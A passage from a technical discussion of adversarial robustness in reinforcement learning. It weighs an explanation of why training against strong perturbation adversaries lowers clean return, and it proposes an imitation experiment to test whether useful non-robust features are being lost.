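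Li and colleagues give a different explanation for policies. They consider perturbations that never change which action is best in the true state. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal without an adversary can also be optimal against the strongest one, so clean return and robustness don't conflict. However, training moves in small steps and can stop at a policy that no small change improves. They argue that a strong adversary creates more of these stopping points, where the policy is robust but earns little. Their training method varies the adversary's strength to avoid them, and produced higher clean and robust returns than training against the strongest adversary throughout.

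The improvement shows that at least part of the loss came from the training method. The rest may have another cause, because the assumption may not hold for the robots. The best torque usually varies smoothly with a robot's position and speed, so two states within the budget will seldom have exactly the same best action. The assumption is more plausible for Atari with a budget of one grey level, for the reason given in the previous section.

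The evidence therefore doesn't establish a common cause. Difficult training may contribute in both fields, but only classifier experiments directly support the loss of useful non-robust features as a cause. An experimenter could test for this loss in policies by training one network to imitate a strong policy's actions on clean frames and another on perturbed frames. Neither network would have to explore or learn from its own mistakes. If the second matched the strong policy's actions less often than the first on new clean frames, even with plenty of data and a larger network, the loss of these features would be a more likely cause than the difficulties of reinforcement learning.
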